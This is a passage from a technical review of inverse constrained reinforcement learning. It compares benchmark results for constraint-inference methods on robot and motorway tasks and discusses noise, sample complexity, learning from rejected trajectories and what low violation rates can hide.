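*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* provides a wider set of tests. Five use simulated robots that must stay on one side of a line, though they could earn more reward by crossing it. Two are driving tasks built from 3,041 scenes recorded on German motorways. In one the car must stay below 40 m/s (144 km/h), and in the other it must keep at least 20 metres from other vehicles.

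The demonstrations come from agents trained under the true constraint, excluding any trajectories that violated it. These experts aren't necessarily optimal, and the learners outperform them in some of the easier tasks. A method that assumes a path must be forbidden if it earns a higher reward than the expert's can therefore rule out paths that are allowed.

The benchmark measures the *violation rate*, which is the share of test runs that break the constraint, and the *feasible reward*, which is what the agent earns before its first violation. Each cell gives the violation rate first.

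| Task | Adversarial | Plain classifier | ICRL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0% / 3,478 | 47% / 870 | 40% / 3,025 | 0% / 3,806 |
| Ant | 0% / 7,214 | 0% / 11,956 | 0% / 8,546 | 2% / 13,670 |
| Pendulum | 100% / 0.9 | 58% / 5.7 | 73% / 1.0 | 39% / 6.6 |
| Walker | 0% / 28 | 0% / 49 | 19% / 127 | 7% / 93 |
| Swimmer | 42% / 578 | 84% / 142 | 88% / 64 | 59% / 191 |
| Motorway, speed | 14% / −19.1 | 33% / −0.3 | 31% / 1.0 | 24% / −0.9 |
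| Motorway, distance | 19% / −17.0 | 33% / 3.8 | 41% / 2.2 | 31% / 4.6 |

The adversarial method had the lowest or joint lowest violation rate in six of the seven tasks. It adds the logarithm of its classifier's output to the reward, much like SafeQIL's penalty for unfamiliar states. On the motorway, its rewards were by far the worst because the car left the road much more often than under the other methods. Leaving the road also avoids violations, since a car off the road isn't speeding or following another car too closely. In Walker, the method had no violations, but its reward was less than a quarter of ICRL's. Excessive caution can't fully explain its low violation rates, though, because in Swimmer it had both the fewest violations and the highest reward.

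It is hard to choose limits that make the test fair. The benchmark's designers first tried speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s, but in many scenes the car was already going faster at the start. A minimum distance of 60 metres would have matched the usual two-second rule, but even an agent that knew this rule often drove off the road to keep the gap.

When two constraints applied on the motorway at once, the learners' violation rates hardly changed, but their rewards fell a lot. None of the methods reliably prevented collisions.

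### Noise and imperfect experts

The benchmark also adds random noise to the robots' movements. In HalfCheetah, the methods still worked with noise of scale 0.001 and 0.01 but began to do worse at 0.1. Moderate noise even reduced violations for ICRL and the plain classifier, because it led them to learn stricter constraints. Similarly, in the slippery grid world of Gaurav and colleagues, some slipping made the learned costs more accurate. However, a lower violation rate doesn't show whether a constraint is more accurate or only stricter.

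In the benchmark's tests with rule-breaking demonstrations, ICRL was the most robust of the four methods, but its performance fell sharply once 80% of the demonstrations contained a violation. Its advantage over VICRL is a little surprising, because VICRL was designed to represent uncertainty about the constraint.

The robot tasks are a weak test of how the methods treat harmless unseen states. If the rule is "don't go further back than −3", everything beyond the line is forbidden, and maximizing reward would lead a learner there. A method that treats every unfamiliar place behind the expert as dangerous would therefore do just as well as one that had learned the actual rule. The benchmark's small grid worlds are more revealing because the learned forbidden regions can be compared directly with the true ones, and most of the learned regions were too large.

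### Does the constraint need to be separate?

ICRL solves three nested problems. It looks for a cost function, a multiplier and a policy:

$$\max_c\;\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\min_\pi\; J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi_E) - J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi)$$

Hugessen and colleagues point out that $\lambda$ and $c$ appear only as a product, so the multiplier is redundant if the learner can scale its costs freely. In the lion cartoon, ICRL might give the lower bridge a cost of 1 and raise the multiplier to 1.5, while plain IRL would reach the same policy by giving the bridge a cost of 1.5. The motivation, according to the web page *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, is that knowing the reward should make the inverse problem easier, but solving a CMDP in every round may make it harder than IRL.

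A feasibility classifier can't be used this way because its cost never exceeds 1, so the cost of a single crossing could never outweigh a reward difference of 1. Hugessen and colleagues therefore tried two other kinds of output. One is linear and clipped to a positive range, with the rewards rescaled to fit. The other is nearly unbounded above and mostly positive, with a penalty on the squared cost along the demonstrations.

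Hugessen and colleagues' regulariser favours feasibility only on the expert's trajectories, whereas Anwar and colleagues' favours it on the learner's as well. Hugessen and colleagues deliberately let the cost grow freely elsewhere, because only the demonstrations are known to be safe. Their simplification removes the multiplier, but the regulariser does nothing to keep the cost low in a harmless state that only the learner visits, such as the empty meadow.

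Two further changes make training more stable. The agent keeps separate Q-functions for reward and cost, because only the cost changes during training. It also periodically resets the last layer of its network. Early in training there is a clear reward and hardly any learned cost, and a network that fits these conditions too closely may be hard to retrain later.

This simpler approach performs well on simulated control tasks, which suggests that the multiplier is unnecessary for reproducing safe behaviour in the training environment. The results are weaker evidence about transfer because, as Yue and colleagues observe, work in this area mostly tests constraints in the environment where the learner inferred them.

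### Training cost against transfer

Yue and colleagues compare ICRL with *inverse reward correction*, which adds a learned term to the known reward and drops the separate constraint. They ask how many samples each approach needs if the learner can try any action in any state equally often. Their upper bound for ICRL is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

apart from constants that depend on the task. This is 100 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 10,000 for 0.99, the value in the SafeQIL experiments. Both figures compare upper bounds, so the real difference could be much smaller, although the constraints did take longer to learn in the paper's grid worlds.

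ICRL uses the extra samples to treat actions the expert never takes more exactly. Such an action must cost more than the expert's behaviour if it would earn more reward, and no more if it wouldn't, so the learner has to estimate which case applies to each action. A corrected reward only has to make the untaken action score no higher than the expert's choice. It may therefore penalise an action that was already unattractive, and this mistake won't show up in the training environment.

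An explicit constraint transfers better, as it did in the grid worlds, because its multiplier can rise when the forbidden route offers more reward. But Yue and colleagues prove that a transferred cost leads to a nearly optimal policy only if the two environments meet a similarity condition, and the learned constraint still depends on the vehicle, as Qadri and colleagues describe.

A designer should be able to combine the two approaches by learning the cost with plain IRL and then using it as a constraint in a new environment, with a budget near zero. A penalty of 1.5 on a short path would then keep the agent off that path, however large the reward. This works only if the permitted paths have almost no cost, which Hugessen and colleagues' regulariser encourages. Even a small error in the learned cost could also rule out a safe path.

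### What examples of bad behaviour add

All these learners have to infer which of their own departures from the expert were forbidden. *OSIL* instead tests a setting in which the learner gets up to 50 trajectories that someone has already rejected, all with high reward and high cost. The learner also gets a much larger set of trajectories with high reward and every level of cost. It isn't given the rewards or costs themselves and can't run trials of its own.

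OSIL learns its cost function by comparing short stretches of behaviour, usually five steps long. If a stretch from a rejected trajectory has a total learned cost of $C_N$ and one from the pool has $C_U$, the model's probability that the rejected one is worse is

$$\frac{e^{C_N}}{e^{C_N}+e^{C_U}}$$

If a stretch of a rejected trajectory has a total learned cost of 3 and a stretch from the pool has a total of 1, the model gives a probability of 0.88 that the rejected stretch is the more dangerous one. Training pushes this probability towards 1, even though some stretches in the pool are just as dangerous. This works on average because the pool is safer. In PointGoal1, for example, the rejected trajectories have a mean cost of 84, compared with 39 for the pool. Harmless stretches of a rejected trajectory also count as rejected, but similar stretches appear in the pool, which lowers their learned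 cost again.

With this approach, the meadow gets a low cost if ordinary recordings cross it, whether or not the best demonstrations do. However, a danger that appears in none of the rejected trajectories gets no higher cost than anything else. The costs of states that appear in neither the ordinary recordings nor the rejected trajectories still depend on extrapolation.

In six tasks with five training runs each, OSIL's policies were generally safer than those of the other offline imitation methods and still earned high rewards. Their costs were close to those of a reference policy trained on the true rewards and costs. Copying the pool gave high rewards but also high costs.

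In PointCircle2, performance fell gradually as the number of rejected trajectories, which serve as negative examples, went from 50 to 20, 10 and 5, but OSIL outperformed the other methods at every number. It also outperformed them when 20% of the rejected trajectories were actually drawn at random from the pool, though its performance fell as the mislabelled share rose. So even a few negative examples are useful, as long as most are labelled correctly.

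None of the methods learned a safe policy when the rejected set also contained trajectories with low reward. An agent can get low reward in many ways, such as by standing still or going in circles, and these trajectories crowded out the dangerous ones. Designers who want to use rejected trajectories therefore need to know why they were rejected.

In the three tasks with speed limits, replacing the learned cost with the true one made almost no difference. In PointGoal1 and PointButton1, a similar task with buttons, policies trained on the learned cost were safe but earned less reward than those trained on the true cost, which suggests that the learned cost also penalised some harmless behaviour.

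None of this shows how much 50 rejected trajectories would improve SafeQIL or ICRL, because OSIL works offline, isn't given the reward and learns from data that already contains violations. A direct test would add the same rejected trajectories to an existing method and change nothing else.

### What a low violation rate can hide

A violation rate is measured only in the states that the trained policy reaches, so it can't reveal needless prohibitions elsewhere, like those PUCL learned around the tall cylinders. These prohibitions start to matter when a new task gives the agent a reason to enter the prohibited states.

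An agent can also have a low violation rate because it does very little. One version of Zhang and colleagues' method had no violations in HalfCheetah because the robot hardly moved. Reporting reward alongside violations exposes the extreme cases, but a moderately low reward is harder to interpret, because the agent may be avoiding harmless states or may just be bad at the task. SafeQIL's negative reward in CarPush2 could easily be due to poor task performance, since even unconstrained SAC scored only 1.5 there, compared with the person's 7.5.

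Few of the comparisons isolate the effect of how a method treats unseen states. SafeQIL and ICRL differ in their training algorithm, their number of training steps, the inputs to their classifiers and how the classifier's output affects the policy, so any of these could explain why one has a lower cost. The experiments that remove one part of SafeQIL at a time come closer to isolating the effect. In those experiments, the penalty for unfamiliar states reduced the average cost, but the cap on their value did not.

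A better test would keep everything else fixed and put rewards in two places the expert never visited, one harmless and one forbidden. A merely cautious method would avoid both. CoCoRL's crossroads, where going straight on was safe but never demonstrated, covers the harmless case, and the position limits in the 2023 benchmark cover the forbidden one.

The tuning is also a problem. Papadopoulos and Vouros tuned SafeQIL and the methods compared with it to improve the balance between reward and cost, which required measuring the true cost. Someone with only the 40 safe demonstrations couldn't have done this. They would have had to choose the strength of the discriminator's slope term, SafeQIL's most sensitive setting, without knowing which value kept the robot out of the hazards.
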